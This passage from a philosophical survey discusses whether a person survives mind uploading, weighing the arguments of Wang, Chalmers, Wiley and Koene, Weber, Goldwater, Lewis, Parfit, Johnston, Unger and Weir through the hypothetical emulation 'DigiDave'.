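So far the deniers could assume that DigiDave is conscious. Wang argues that what makes a being conscious also ties its consciousness to one particular body. The argument relies on mortal computation, which can't outlast the hardware doing it. Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, since anyone can move it to a new machine when the old one breaks. A mortal system needs a constant supply of energy to keep itself going. It develops its settings by slowly adjusting to the quirks of its own parts, so those settings would be useless in another machine, and its abilities decay as its parts do.

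Wang thinks that brains work in this way and that consciousness depends on it. The brain uses much less energy in deep anaesthesia and coma. Every experience belongs to a particular subject, as mortal computation belongs to a particular piece of hardware. And consciousness fails as the brain does, in degenerative disease and finally in death. The dilemma follows:

1. Either DigiDave is conscious or he isn't.
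2. If he isn't conscious, nothing worth continuing has continued.
3. If he is conscious, his consciousness depends on his own hardware and its history, so it is his and not Dave's.
4. Either way, Dave's consciousness has not continued.

Few people would dispute the second line. The third is compatible with giving DigiDave full moral status, because it describes a conscious being with a life of his own to lose. But such a being would require a much more unusual machine than the clinic's server. Wang thinks an emulation running as ordinary software, which the clinic could back up and move, would not be conscious at all.

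An obvious objection is that the brain replaces its own materials all the time, so if consciousness is tied to particular hardware, Dave should lose his every few years even without treatment at a clinic. Wang replies that in normal life the brain does the replacing, and fits the new material into a system that keeps regulating and repairing itself, whereas engineers who install chips replace that system with something else. One chip may make little difference, but the damage builds up, and at some point the patient is a different subject. Wang doesn't say where that point is, but the reply is still reasonable, and close to what Weber and Olson say about things that keep themselves in existence.

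The weak step is from "this consciousness depends on this hardware" to "this consciousness belongs to somebody new". Even if every experience depends on a particular piece of hardware, one person might have experiences that depend first on one piece and later on another. Psychological theorists think this happens in uploading. To rule it out, Wang has to assume that a subject can't outlive the hardware, and anyone who accepts that already has a reason to deny that DigiDave is Dave. Functionalists will also reject the account of consciousness that the dilemma starts from. They can still deny that Dave survives, since Olson's argument about shoes and telegraphs works just as well if the computer is conscious.

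## The view that the emulation is the original person

Many people who think Dave could survive uploading start from the idea that his brain might survive having its neurons replaced one at a time, as a watch can survive having its wheels and springs replaced. They agree with their opponents that DigiDave is conscious and has full moral status, but they also think that he is Dave.

The simplest reason for this view is psychological continuity. Olson, who rejects the view, explains that the mental life of DigiDave, Dave's emulation, comes from Dave's in much the same way that Dave's mental life today comes from his mental life yesterday.

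Walker tells a story to make this view easier to believe. Scientists discover that alien machines have always scanned every sleeping human at night, vaporised the body and replaced it with an exact copy, because radiation from an ancient war would otherwise kill us within three days. If a person needs the same body from one day to the next, then nobody in the story is more than a day old. Walker expects most people to conclude instead that they have existed for years. Hardly anyone would stop looking after their children because they thought somebody else was the real parent. He suspects that people refuse the teletransporter mainly because they fear the unknown. An opponent can reply that people would carry on from habit whether or not they were right, and Walker agrees that the story doesn't refute the opponent.

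In another of Walker's cases, Dave will have a massive stroke within twelve hours and lose many of his memories and much of his intelligence. The aliens can make a replica of him with healthy arteries, but they will let only one body live. Most people Walker has asked would save the replica. Walker stipulates that the choice is purely selfish and that Dave would rather live with the stroke than die, so choosing the replica seems to make sense only if Dave expects to be the replica. But the poll was informal, and a follower of Parfit could make the same choice without believing the replica was Dave.

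### One per cent a month

Chalmers bases his argument that the original person survives on a case of gradual uploading, in which silicon circuits replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month. He assumes that Dave stays conscious throughout, as his argument about fading experience suggests. Dave1 is the man after one month, Dave2 is the man after two, and so on up to Dave100, whose brain is all silicon.

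1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's Dave.
2. If so, Dave100 is Dave.
3. So Dave100 is Dave.

Line 2 is just the rule that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. An opponent therefore has to reject line 1 and say that one month's work kills Dave. But the surgeon could do that month's work one neuron at a time, and the opponent would then have to say that replacing a single neuron with a working substitute killed him. If that can kill someone, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing all of us without our noticing.

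The opponent can avoid this by saying that survival comes in degrees. Perhaps Dave5 survives almost completely as Dave6 but much less as Dave60, and the treatment kills Dave slowly over eight years. Chalmers doesn't see why we should prefer this view to the view that Dave is there throughout. The brain also replaces its own matter over the years, so if slow replacement is slow death, ordinary life may be slow death too. Wang replies that the brain normally does the replacing itself. This is a real difference, but it seems small when each chip does exactly what its neuron did.

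Chalmers concludes that Dave very plausibly survives gradual uploading, at least to the extent that anyone survives over a period of years. Some biological theorists should agree because, as Weber points out, the standard biological view doesn't treat the brain as essential to the organism. On this view, a man with a silicon brain and a living body could still be the same animal.

Chalmers then speeds up the treatment. If Dave can survive it over eight years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it in an afternoon. If he is awake the whole time, replacing a few neurons doesn't interrupt his experience, so his consciousness continues from each moment to the next, and therefore through the whole afternoon. Chalmers takes a single stream of consciousness like this to be an extremely strong reason to say that one person has lived through it. The surgeon could then take minutes, then seconds,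 and at the limit replace the whole brain at once. Chalmers finds it hard to see why this should differ in principle from taking a second, and if it doesn't, Dave survives instant uploading too.

He admits that the case for continuous consciousness is weaker at these speeds, because large parts of the brain change between one moment and the next. But perhaps Dave doesn't need an unbroken stream of consciousness. In *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, Wiley describes patients whose bodies cooled to below 14°C during heart surgery or in freezing water. Neurons stop working below about 21°C, so in the coldest patient no neuron fired for an hour. She recovered, and nobody thinks she woke up as a different person. But she woke with the same brain, so her case doesn't show that Dave could wake with a new one.

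According to Chalmers, the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. If shipwrights replace a ship's planks one by one, most people would say that it is still the same ship, even if the work takes only a few days, whereas a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers isn't sure how much this applies to people. Whether a ship is the same one may depend on how we choose to talk, but whether Dave wakes up doesn't seem to.

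### From gradual replacement to a scan

Even instant replacement could happen inside Dave's skull, whereas the clinic builds DigiDave somewhere else from a record. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, try to show that this difference doesn't matter. They argue against people who think Dave would survive gradual replacement but not a destructive scan, even if both procedures worked perfectly. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that both procedures produce brains of artificial neurons that are identical down to the last atom.

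Their argument uses instant replacement as a stepping stone. Tiny devices learn the neurons' jobs, as in gradual uploading, but then someone throws a switch and they all take over at once. Two links join gradual replacement to the scan:

- **Speed:** gradual and instant replacement differ only in how fast the new parts take over.
- **Distance:** instant replacement and a destructive scan differ only in how far the new brain is from the old one.

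Wiley and Koene point out that even "gradual" replacement would be quick. The devices would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second to finish in a hundred days, or a million every second to finish in one day. If Dave survives the slow procedure but not the instant one, there may be an exact speed above which he dies. The man who gets up after a procedure just above that speed would be somebody else, even though his brain would be identical to the one Dave would have had after a procedure just below it.

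The alternative is that Dave survives less fully as the speed rises, so that some procedures produce a man who is 30 per cent Dave and 70 per cent somebody new. Wiley and Koene can barely imagine part of a person surviving, and they can't make sense of creating a fraction of a new person. They also argue that no test could detect a connection between speed and identity, since the finished brains are the same. They think the default should be the simpler theory, that there is no connection.

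Wiley and Koene treat distance in the same way. Replacing neurons in place does move something, though many people assume it doesn't. A device can't occupy the same space as the neuron it replaces, so their centres are about 10 to 100 microns apart, and the neuron's function jumps across that gap without passing through the space between. If Dave can survive jumps of this size, Wiley and Koene ask why he couldn't survive one of a few metres or several light years. They suspect that a limit somewhere in between would only reflect human size, since much smaller aliens might not share our sense that microns are negligible and metres are not.

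They also add up the jumps. If each of 86 billion neurons jumps only 10 microns, the total is 860 kilometres, far more than the width of an operating theatre. This part of the argument isn't convincing, because a crowd of a million people who each shuffle forward a metre hasn't moved a thousand kilometres. But the distance link doesn't need the sum, because any limit on how far Dave can jump would still look arbitrary.

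One objection is that the same reasoning would "prove" that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Wiley and Koene answer that everybody already agrees that a heap differs from a grain. In Dave's case, the dispute is about whether the two ends differ at all.

Even if both links hold, they show only that gradual replacement and scanning have the same result. A pessimist who thinks scanning kills Dave can conclude that gradual replacement kills him too. Wiley and Koene acknowledge this and offer separate reasons for optimism. Our bodies and old buildings survive the replacement of most of their matter, and a book survives in new copies. Most people would accept the point about bodies, but much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a person is like a book.

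Weber objects that Wiley and Koene, in relying so much on the identical end product, seem to think that what two beings are like settles whether they are the same person. Fluke, who came from a faulty disk, is a counterexample. If history matters in his case, it could also matter for the procedures, which have different histories.

### Weber's reply

Weber breaks the speed link. He doesn't contest the distance link, and his own view treats instant replacement and scanning alike. He thinks that Dave can survive gradual replacement but neither of the other two, a position he calls selective optimism. (He quotes Olson doubting whether anyone holds it.)

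He starts with ordinary objects. A tree that grows new leaves every spring is still the same tree, but if someone destroyed all its cells and instantly replaced them, it would be a different tree. Likewise, a garage that replaces a car's faulty parts returns the same car to the customer. If the mechanics threw away every part one night and assembled the same model from new ones, the customer would get a different car.

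So the speed of replacement seems to matter for trees and cars. Weber agrees that it would be strange if speed mattered in itself, and thinks it matters because it affects immanent causation, in which a thing causes its own later states. A new part becomes an old part once it has worked alongside the others for a while. When replacement is slow enough, old parts, including some that were new not long before, contribute most to causing the thing's next state.

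He illustrates this with an object made of a hundred parts, where each new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If one part changes per unit, then after ten units only three parts are still new, and old parts cause 97 per cent of the object's next state. The figure falls to 85 per cent if five parts change per unit, and to 70 per cent if ten do. On the same assumptions, changing 34 parts per unit would replace every part in three units, before any new part had become old, and the figure would be zero, as it is for instant replacement.

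In Dave's case, then, gradual uploading involves a single brain that slowly turns from flesh into silicon. Instant replacement and scanning each involve two brains, one of which stops existing when the other starts work. If a person lasts only as long as his mental hardware does, Dave survives only the gradual procedure.

Weber's account also explains why the devices in Wiley and Koene's example don't count as parts of Dave's brain before someone throws the switch. Until then, they only monitor his neurons. But suppose each device had shared its neuron's work for a year, and the surgeon then switched off all the neurons at once. The devices would already be established parts of his brain, so it seems that Dave should survive. If so, a new part's role in Dave's mental life matters more than how fast the surgeon replaces his neurons.

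Weber still has to choose between a sharp limit and a blurred one, and he would accept a blurred one. Above some level of immanent causation, Dave definitely survives, and below it there are cases in which it is indeterminate whether he does. Weber admits that this is hard to believe about oneself. He suggests that it seems impossible because we imagine our own survival from the inside, and nobody can imagine having a borderline experience. He also points out that if trees and cars survive gradual replacement but not sudden replacement, we already have to accept one kind of limit or the other for them. Wiley and Koene would have to explain why people are different.

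A psychological theorist may well think that people differ from cars. A car has no point of view, and perhaps Dave can go wherever his mental life goes, whatever hardware it runs on. Weber assumes without proof that a person needs lasting mental hardware, and he says his case isn't definitive. But his argument does give selective optimists, who would accept the slow treatment and refuse the scan, a reason to treat the two differently, which answers the charge that they are inconsistent.

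### What kind of thing a clinic could upload

Goldwater has a different objection to the move from replacement to scanning. He denies that gradual uploading is uploading at all. Replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit is not a slow way of faxing it, because nobody else has received a fax at the end. Gradual replacement turns Dave into a cyborg, whereas a scan sends information out of his body to a separate machine. Goldwater therefore thinks that replacement inside Dave's skull, however fast, gives no evidence about whether Dave could survive being sent somewhere else.

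In Wiley and Koene's terms, this challenges the distance link. On this view, the important difference is between staying inside the original object and leaving it, not between moving microns and moving metres. That seems a better place for a boundary, but Chalmers also mentions a kind of gradual uploading in which an outside computer takes over the work of each neuron and stays in touch with the brain by radio. Halfway through, half of Dave's thinking happens in a computer across the room. Goldwater would need to say whether that computer is by then part of Dave, and the answer isn't obvious.

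Goldwater's main argument doesn't depend on whether we call gradual replacement "uploading", which Weber thinks is only a question about words. Drawing on his comparison with faxing, Goldwater argues that if a clinic can upload Dave himself, Dave must be able to exist in as many places as there are copies. A brain can't do that but a novel can, so he concludes that Dave would have to be abstract.

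Goldwater thinks that talk of "transferring" memories hides the difference between moving them and copying them. In Locke's example, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body and carries the prince's memories with it. In a brain transplant, the memories move with the brain. Both are like posting a letter, since whatever holds the memories moves too, while a scan only produces a second set, like faxing the letter. Stories about transplants may therefore make survival through uploading seem more plausible than it is.

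He doesn't say whether people are abstract. He says defenders of uploading should stop trying to prove that DigiDave is the same particular thing as Dave, and should argue instead that a mind can have many instances. If nobody can make good sense of that idea, he concludes, uploading is impossible.

### Two emulations at once

Walker accepts that a person can have many instances. Some other optimists also allow for several survivors, but without treating people as abstract. Their views differ most clearly when the scan destroys Dave's brain and the technicians run the file in both Leeds and Perth, producing A and B.

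| View | People before the scan | People after A and B wake | Does Dave survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons as types | One type with one instance | One type with two instances, at least at first | Yes as a type, no as an instance |
| Lewis's shared stages | Two, who share one body | Two | Yes, both of the people who shared the body do |
| Branching identity | One | Two | Yes, in both, although A is not B |

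**Persons as types.** Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but anyone can still read the play. Your copy and mine are different books, yet both contain the real *Hamlet*. Walker thinks that people who use A and B to argue against survival miss a similar point, because A and B are different tokens, or instances, of the same type. He thinks the bodily theory of identity is right about tokens and the psychological theory is right about types. He compares insisting that only one of two exactly similar emulations can be Dave to holding a lottery to decide which copy in a bookshop is *Hamlet*. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* also uses types and tokens to allow for branching.

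This explains why people may refuse the teletransporter if they would lose a token just to save three weeks on a spaceship, but choose the replica if the alternative is a stroke. It also explains why BioDave has the better claim after a harmless scan. He is the same type and the same token as Dave, while DigiDave is only the same type.

The main problem with treating a person as a type is that types don't seem to feel or do anything. Parfit thought it would be inappropriate to love a type as one loves a person, and that a type couldn't love anyone back. Olson objects that abstract things don't act or change. Goldwater replies that people do love symphonies, and that composers revise them. He also suggests that a type might act through its instances, much as someone who believed he was a soul could still say "I can run fast" when his body did the running.

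These replies work better for running than for pain. Suppose somebody tortures A in Leeds while B has breakfast in Perth. A defender might say that Dave is in agony in Leeds and comfortable in Perth, just as a theatre company can perform *Hamlet* badly in one city and well in another. But a bad performance doesn't harm the play. The particular being in Leeds needs help, and he seems to be the one with moral status. Yet on Walker's view, it was the type that survived the scan. An optimist therefore can't easily use this view to claim that the being with moral status is also the one that survived.

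The other difficulty is that A and B soon differ. Walker agrees that a thousand emulations would have different experiences as soon as they left the clinic. He answers that this doesn't matter at the moment they wake, when they could all be in identical rooms. But Dave wants to survive for longer than a moment. Wiley, who also thinks of identity in terms of types, says that two instances become two types once they diverge. If any difference is enough, Dave becomes a new type every time he has a new thought. If small differences don't count, defenders of the view have to say how much A and B can change before they stop being the same person, and thirty years of separate experience might well be enough.

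David Lewis treated people as concrete and kept the ordinary logic of identity. He thought that a person extends through time as a road extends through space, and is made up of brief stages, such as Dave on Tuesday morning, joined by psychological continuity. Two people can share stages, just as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. So if the clinic runs both A and B, there were two people all along, one whose life leads to Leeds and one whose life leads to Perth, and both were at Dave's wedding.

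The wedding guests would have counted only one groom. Lewis could say they were right in the everyday sense, because we normally count people who share their present stage as one. But it is odd that the strict number of grooms depends on what technicians do decades later. If someone in Oslo runs the file a hundred years from now, there were three grooms at the wedding. And when Dave lay in the scanner wondering whether he would wake in Leeds, two people were wondering this. Only one of them would wake there, and neither could have known which he was.

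Goldwater points out that thinking of people as stretched out in time doesn't by itself show that anyone survives a scan. On the usual version of this metaphysics, there is an object made of Napoleon's stages followed by those of the International Space Station, but Napoleon didn't become a space station. Lewis can exclude this case because he requires psychological continuity between a person's stages, and there is none between Napoleon and the station. But Weber and other opponents dispute whether a scan provides the right sort of continuity. Lewis's account explains how there could be two survivors but leaves open whether there are any.

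Wiley and Koene prefer to say that a person can split into several descendants, each with an equal claim to the past they share. Michael Cerullo also defends this view, which he calls branching identity. Wiley compares the split to cell division, in which one cell becomes two and neither is the original or the copy.

To make this consistent, Wiley treats personal identity as a one-way relation from a later person back to an earlier one, like memory. A was Dave and B was Dave, but it doesn't follow that A is B. This relation is not numerical identity, which runs both ways and can't hold between one person and two different people. Wiley accepts this and blames the confusion on using the same word for both relations. But this answers a different question from whether DigiDave is numerically identical to Dave, and the answer looks close to Parfit's.

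Dave may also find branching identity hard to use. Wiley thinks it is essentially nonsense to ask who you will become, and that you should ask how future people will feel about you instead. But in Olson's example, kidnappers tell Dave to choose whether they will torture BioDave or DigiDave, so he has to think about the future. Both will remember making the choice. Branching identity seems to imply that Dave has equal reason to dread either outcome, whereas Olson, and probably most people, would much rather the emulation suffered the pain.

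Wiley thinks that a harmless scan of Dave succeeds, because somebody who was Dave wakes in the computer. In his view, the only drawback is that somebody else gets up from the table feeling that it failed. He says that anyone who minds this should insist on destructive uploading. That advice would spare someone disappointment if branching identity is true, but following it would kill Dave if branching identity is false.

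## The view that identity is not what matters in survival

People who disagree about whether DigiDave is Dave usually agree that the answer matters greatly to Dave. If DigiDave will be Dave, Dave can look forward to waking up in the computer; otherwise, he is about to die. Parfit rejects this assumption in *The Unimportance of Identity*. On his view, Dave's special reason to care about a future person comes mostly from a psychological relation between them. In ordinary life this relation comes with being the same person, but it can also hold between different people.

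Special concern here means the kind people have for their own futures. Dave might mind his daughter's toothache more than his own, but he can't dread it as something he will go through. Parfit imagines someone who would rather suffer severe pain on any other day than mild pain on a Tuesday. This is irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to mind a pain more. Most people think "it will be mine" is a good reason to mind a pain more, but Parfit disagrees.

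### Relation R

Parfit calls what matters in survival "relation R", which combines psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as Dave remembering his wedding, carrying out a plan he made last week, or still disliking olives. Continuity, as psychological theorists of identity use the word, consists of overlapping chains of these links.

Connectedness comes in degrees, and on Parfit's view, weaker connections justify less concern. So Dave at forty may have less reason for special concern about himself at eighty than about himself next week. On his first morning, DigiDave is closely connected to Dave, by about as many memories and intentions as usually connect Dave on waking to himself the night before.

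Like psychological theories of identity, relation R has a narrow version, which requires the normal cause (enough of the same brain lasting throughout), and a widest version, which allows any cause, including a scanner and a file. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer 2020) gives the widest version as Parfit's account of what matters. Fluke still doesn't qualify, because nothing in him came from Dave.

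### Two bodies with half a brain each

One of Parfit's arguments starts from the fact that some people have lost the use of half their brain through a stroke or an injury with little psychological change. Suppose that each half of Dave's brain could support his whole mental life. His body is failing, so surgeons destroy one half and put the other into the empty skull of a body just like his. Anyone who thinks that Dave could survive a transplant of his whole brain, and could survive with half of it, should agree that the man who wakes up is Dave.

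Now suppose that the surgeons put each half into a new body and two men wake up, Lefty and Righty. Philosophers call this fission. The argument goes:

1. If only Lefty wakes up, he is Dave, and Dave's relation to him contains everything that matters in survival.
2. If Righty wakes up as well, Dave's relation to Lefty is just the same in itself.
3. So Dave's relation to Lefty still contains everything that matters, and so does his relation to Righty.
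4. But Dave can't be both men, because they are two people, and nothing makes him one of them rather than the other.
5. So identity isn't what matters in survival.

The third line is the most persuasive part of the argument. If the surgeons told Dave that both transplants were likely to succeed, it would be very odd for him to beg them to let one fail so that he didn't die. Two successes can hardly be as bad as death when either alone would have saved him.

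Parfit uses a story to answer the objection that having no rival is part of what matters. In a community where every birth produces twins, a child who loses its twin suffers psychological damage, so parents think it very important for each child to have one. Then some of them have triplets. Strictly speaking, these children have no twin, but it would be silly to grieve over that, since what protects a child is having at least one sibling. Parfit thinks the loss of identity in fission is just as trivial. Like a triplet who has no twin, Dave has no single continuer because there is more than one.

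The fourth line can also be disputed. If people have souls, Dave's soul might go with Lefty, which would make him Lefty and not Righty. Parfit accepts that this could have been true but sees no good evidence that it is. Lewis also rejects the fourth line, because he thinks two people shared Dave's body all along and both survive. On his account, caring about relation R should be the same as caring about one's own survival.

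Parfit replied that identity and relation R don't always coincide, even on Lewis's account. Before the operation, the two people share a stage that is related by R to both futures, although each person will have only one of them. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) gives a version with computers. Suppose the clinic runs Dave's file in Leeds and Perth, and the Perth machine then burns out. On Lewis's account, one of the two people who lay in the scanner has died, but somebody still alive in Leeds is psychologically continuous with him. He therefore got what he wanted if he cared about relation R, but not if he cared about his own survival. Lewis conceded that in such cases the only rational wish is for *someone* to be continuous with you. His attempt to keep identity important seems to me to fail here, though his account of who exists could still be right.

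### From a divided brain to a scan

The fission argument can't show that Dave loses nothing by the scan, as Parfit (1993) says in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*. Lefty and Righty each have half of Dave's brain, so relation R has its normal cause in both. DigiDave has none of Dave's brain. Someone could accept the whole argument but still believe that the cause matters enormously, and so conclude that DigiDave gives Dave nothing of what matters in survival.

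The fission argument does have a conditional lesson for uploading. If one emulation would give Dave what matters, then two would as well. Suppose that each computer has a 70% chance of running the file properly, independently of the other, and that the scan will destroy Dave's brain whatever happens. With one computer, he has a 70% chance of a continuer. With two, the chances are:

- at least one works: 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%
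- exactly one works: 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%

If Dave needs exactly one continuer to survive, the second computer cuts his chance of survival from 70% to 42%, and he should pay the clinic to leave it switched off. Hardly anyone willing to have the scan would do that, because they would think of the second computer as a spare.

To persuade someone who doubts that even one emulation would help, Parfit needs another argument. It is more abstract:

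1. Personal identity just consists in certain other facts, about bodies, brains and mental lives.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter.
3. So identity can't be what matters.

Parfit explains "just consists in" with an example about trees. If you know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and someone tells you there is a copse there, you learn something about the word "copse" but nothing more about the hill. He thinks that once we know everything about the physical and psychological continuities, being told that a later person is Dave is like being told that the trees are a copse.

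Parfit then imagines that all his brain cells have a fatal defect and that surgeons can replace them with sound copies. They could do it in a hundred operations, each removing one part and inserting its replacement, or they could remove all the old parts before inserting any new ones. He ends up with the same new cells either way. On a theory that requires a lasting brain, though, he survives the first procedure and dies in the second, and the only difference between the procedures is the order of removal and insertion. Parfit thinks this order obviously couldn't matter in itself. If his ceasing to exist involves nothing more than this, then ceasing to exist doesn't matter either.

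This view is awkward for Weber, who would accept slow replacement but refuse sudden replacement. Parfit can grant everything Weber says about trees, cars and lasting hardware. Even if sudden replacement ends one brain and starts another, it doesn't follow that Dave should be afraid of it.

If the reasoning extends to scanning, Dave may have lost little in destructive uploading even if DigiDave isn't Dave. The process destroyed his body, but someone woke up with his memories, his affection for his wife and his half-finished plans, and has them because Dave did. Biological theorists could therefore be right that Dave died but wrong about how bad that was for him.

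I don't think the argument compels anyone to go that far. Parfit's surgical example is effective because the two operations differ so little. A scan differs from a night's sleep in material, mechanism and place, and an opponent may think that one of these matters in itself. Parfit himself claimed in 1993 only that if anything has the kind of significance most of us give to identity, it is relation R with any cause, and he said that this view needed a separate defence.

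### Status, identity and special concern

The debate about emulations usually involves moral status and personal identity, and Parfit's view adds relation R. If DigiDave has moral status, everyone has a reason not to hurt him, including people who never met Dave. If relation R holds between Dave and DigiDave, Dave has a further reason of his own to care what happens to DigiDave, like the reason people have to save for old age or dread the dentist. Whether Dave and DigiDave are the same person may make no difference to either reason.

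A wholly selfish Dave would not pay to spare DigiDave pain just because DigiDave has moral status. But on Parfit's view, he has a reason to pay even if DigiDave will be someone else, because DigiDave's future is connected to him in whatever way makes his own future worth caring about.

| Later being | Moral status equal to Dave's? | Relation R to Dave as he was before the scan? | Is he Dave? |
|---|---|---|---|
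| BioDave, after a harmless scan | Yes | Yes | Yes, on most views |
| DigiDave, if conscious | Yes | Yes, if any cause will do | Disputed |
| Fluke, if conscious | Yes | No | No |
| Dave's twin | Yes | No | No |
| Dave's living body, permanently unconscious | Disputed | No | Yes, on biological views |

Dave should be sorry if somebody deletes Fluke, but he has no more reason to be sorry than anyone else. The last row is the reverse of DigiDave's. If a biological theorist is right, Dave will still exist in the hospital bed, but he has nothing to look forward to or fear in that future.

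Relation R also has a direction, so the timing of the scan matters. Parfit notes that when one person divides into two, both are psychologically continuous with the original but not with each other. Dave, before a harmless scan, therefore has relation R to DigiDave, but BioDave, after the scan, does not. If a nurse offers BioDave a fatal injection because his emulation is running well, he can refuse it consistently with Parfit's view. But it is strange that a five-minute delay between scanning and dying should matter so much, when it adds only five minutes that DigiDave won't remember. A follower of Parfit may have to say that BioDave's death would be nearly as harmless as Dave's would have been during the scan.

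Parfit also thinks that questions about identity differ in kind from questions about consciousness. He considers operations in which surgeons replace some proportion of a person's cells with exact duplicates. When the proportion is 30, 50 or 70 per cent, nobody knows whether to say that the patient is still the same person. It is hard to believe that the answer depends on some critical set of cells, and nobody could ever find such a set, since every patient would wake up convinced that he was the same person. Parfit concludes that in the middle cases the question has no answer and that there is no further fact we have failed to learn. He compares it to asking whether a stereo is still the same one after you have replaced half the components.

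Suppose we find an alien creature wriggling after an injury, and we know everything about its nerves and behaviour. Parfit thinks the creature must either be in pain or not, and finds it incredible that this could be a question about words. If he is right about both pain and identity, then whether DigiDave suffers may be a serious question about what is going on in the computer, but when we ask whether DigiDave is Dave, we are asking how to describe something we already understand.

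Most people feel that "will I wake up?" is as real a question as "will it hurt?" Parfit agrees that we feel this but argues that it is an illusion. When a doctor says that an operation may be painful, it could either hurt or not. Once Dave knows exactly what the clinic will do and who will wake up remembering what, no second possibility remains, unless he has a soul or something like it. A further-fact theorist thinks he does, and Parfit's argument does not refute her. But Parfit does show that people who reject any such thing have to explain what they are still wondering about.

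### Johnston on ordinary self-concern

Mark Johnston accepts much of what Parfit says about fission. Garrett (2004), in *Johnston on Fission*, quotes him as saying that he wouldn't make a significant sacrifice to ensure that only one half of his brain was successfully transplanted, even though he thinks he would definitely survive only in that case. But Johnston denies that we can infer much from this about life outside such cases.

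His reason is that ordinary self-concern assumes that there is a definite answer as to which future person, if any, is you, and that only one future person will carry on your mental life. Fission breaks both assumptions, so it is unclear whether self-concern applies to Lefty and Righty. It would be reasonable for Dave to extend it to both of them, since that is the most natural response to a bizarre case. In normal cases, he should still care about tomorrow because it will be *his* tomorrow.

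Garrett asks why self-concern should depend on having a single continuer. Everyone so far has had just one, but we don't conclude that self-concern depends on living within reach of the Earth just because everyone so far has done so. He also doubts that fission is indeterminate. In a typical indeterminate case something is missing, such as the old body after teletransportation, whereas in fission everything is there twice. Parfit adds that Johnston's position is unstable. If being definitely dead would matter greatly, no longer being definitely alive ought to matter at least somewhat, but Johnston says that in fission it doesn't.

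These complaints are fair, but Johnston can be right without answering all of them. The fission argument describes one case in which special concern makes sense without identity. That refutes the claim that *only* identity ever matters, but I agree with Johnston that a single exception doesn't show that identity never matters.

Johnston's position offers little support for extending self-concern to DigiDave, though. He extends it along a version of relation R based in the brain, and Lefty and Righty each have part of Dave's brain. Someone who agrees with him could accept fission calmly but still refuse the scan.

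Johnston also attacks the more abstract argument about copses and brain cells. He calls it an "Argument from Below" because it bases the importance of identity on the lower-level facts that make it up. He thinks those facts can instead get their importance from identity. For example, the order in which surgeons remove and insert cells may matter only because it determines whether Dave lives or dies.

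Parfit tests Johnston's reasoning on a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. Few people think a heartbeat has value in itself. By Johnston's reasoning, we could say that being alive is good, that this man's heartbeat amounts to his being alive, and that it is therefore worth keeping his heart beating for years. Parfit thinks this gives the word "alive" more weight than the facts it describes. However, some people do accept that conclusion about such patients, and they won't count it against Johnston's reasoning.

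Johnston also objects that the argument proves too much. If everything consists in fundamental particles, and no particle matters in itself, then nothing matters at all. Parfit answers that he has a closer relation in mind. Someone who knew about Dave's brain and memories, and understood the word "person", could work out the facts about Dave's identity, but nobody could work out all the important facts about Dave from the movements of his particles and a good knowledge of English. The reply seems to me to succeed, but it makes the argument depend on whether identity really is like the copse.

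### Unger on the physical basis of the mind

Peter Unger's objection bears more directly on uploading. In *Précis of Identity, consciousness and value*, Unger (1990) calls his account of survival psychologically aimed and physically based, and accuses Lewis, Nozick, Parfit and Shoemaker of having "vastly" underrated physical continuity. He thinks that for a person to survive, both their mind and its physical basis must continue. He isn't saying that Dave is an animal, and in other work he argues that biological accounts of what we are fit badly with how we think about prudence and morality.

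Unger distinguishes a person's core psychology, the basic capacities to think and feel that nearly everyone has, from the memories and traits that make someone distinctive. As Parfit describes the view, all that matters is that enough of the brain lasts to support minimal psychological functioning.

A case much like one Bernard Williams made famous shows the appeal of this. A doctor tells Dave that a disease will wipe out his memories and change his character completely, and that the man left in his bed will then be in agony for a month. Dave would probably be terrified for himself, even though hardly anything would be left of relation R by the time the agony began. He and the man in the bed would share a brain that can still feel pain, and that seems to be enough to make Dave dread what will happen to that man.

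DigiDave is the opposite case, since he has all of Dave's memories but no part of Dave's brain. On Unger's account, Dave has no special reason to look forward to DigiDave's life, although he has the same moral reasons as anyone else to hope it goes well.

Parfit says his fission argument still works on this account, since Lefty and Righty would each have enough brain. Unger disagrees, because he would regret the "loss of focus" that comes when one life turns into two. That may be a real loss, but it is hard to believe that it is nearly as bad as dying.

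The two sides seem to be stuck on the question of causes. Parfit can ask why it should matter in itself that the same tissue carries on, and Unger can ask the same about somebody in a computer seeming to remember Dave's wedding because a scanner read the memory off. The disease case suggests that memory and character aren't everything, but it doesn't decide between the two sides, because the old brain and the capacity to feel continue together and we can't tell which of them Dave's fear depends on. The only way to separate them is to move the capacity to new hardware, and then we are back to asking what Dave should feel about DigiDave.

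### The dilemma for transhumanism

Weir thinks that Parfit's arguments create a serious problem for transhumanists who want people to upload themselves. They promise that you personally will escape death and enjoy a far better life. Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", for example, is signed "Your Possible Future Self". When somebody asks how a person could get into a computer, however, they tend to say that a person is a continuing psychological pattern. Ray Kurzweil, for one, has described himself as principally a pattern that persists in time. Weir's argument is roughly this:

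1. The reason for wanting to upload assumes that your own future existence matters a great deal.
2. If identity is just a matter of psychological or physical continuity, your own future existence doesn't matter in that way, as Parfit argued.
3. So the reason for wanting to upload assumes that identity is something more than continuity.
4. The reason for thinking that you can upload assumes that it is nothing more.
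5. So the two reasons can't both be good ones.

An enthusiast could attack the second line with an example from Ernest Sosa. In it, someone loves cubes but has never cared about solids with six square faces. When he learns that cubes are just such solids, he should start to value them, and he need not stop loving cubes. Similarly, Dave could learn that identity is a kind of psychological continuity and come to value that continuity too.

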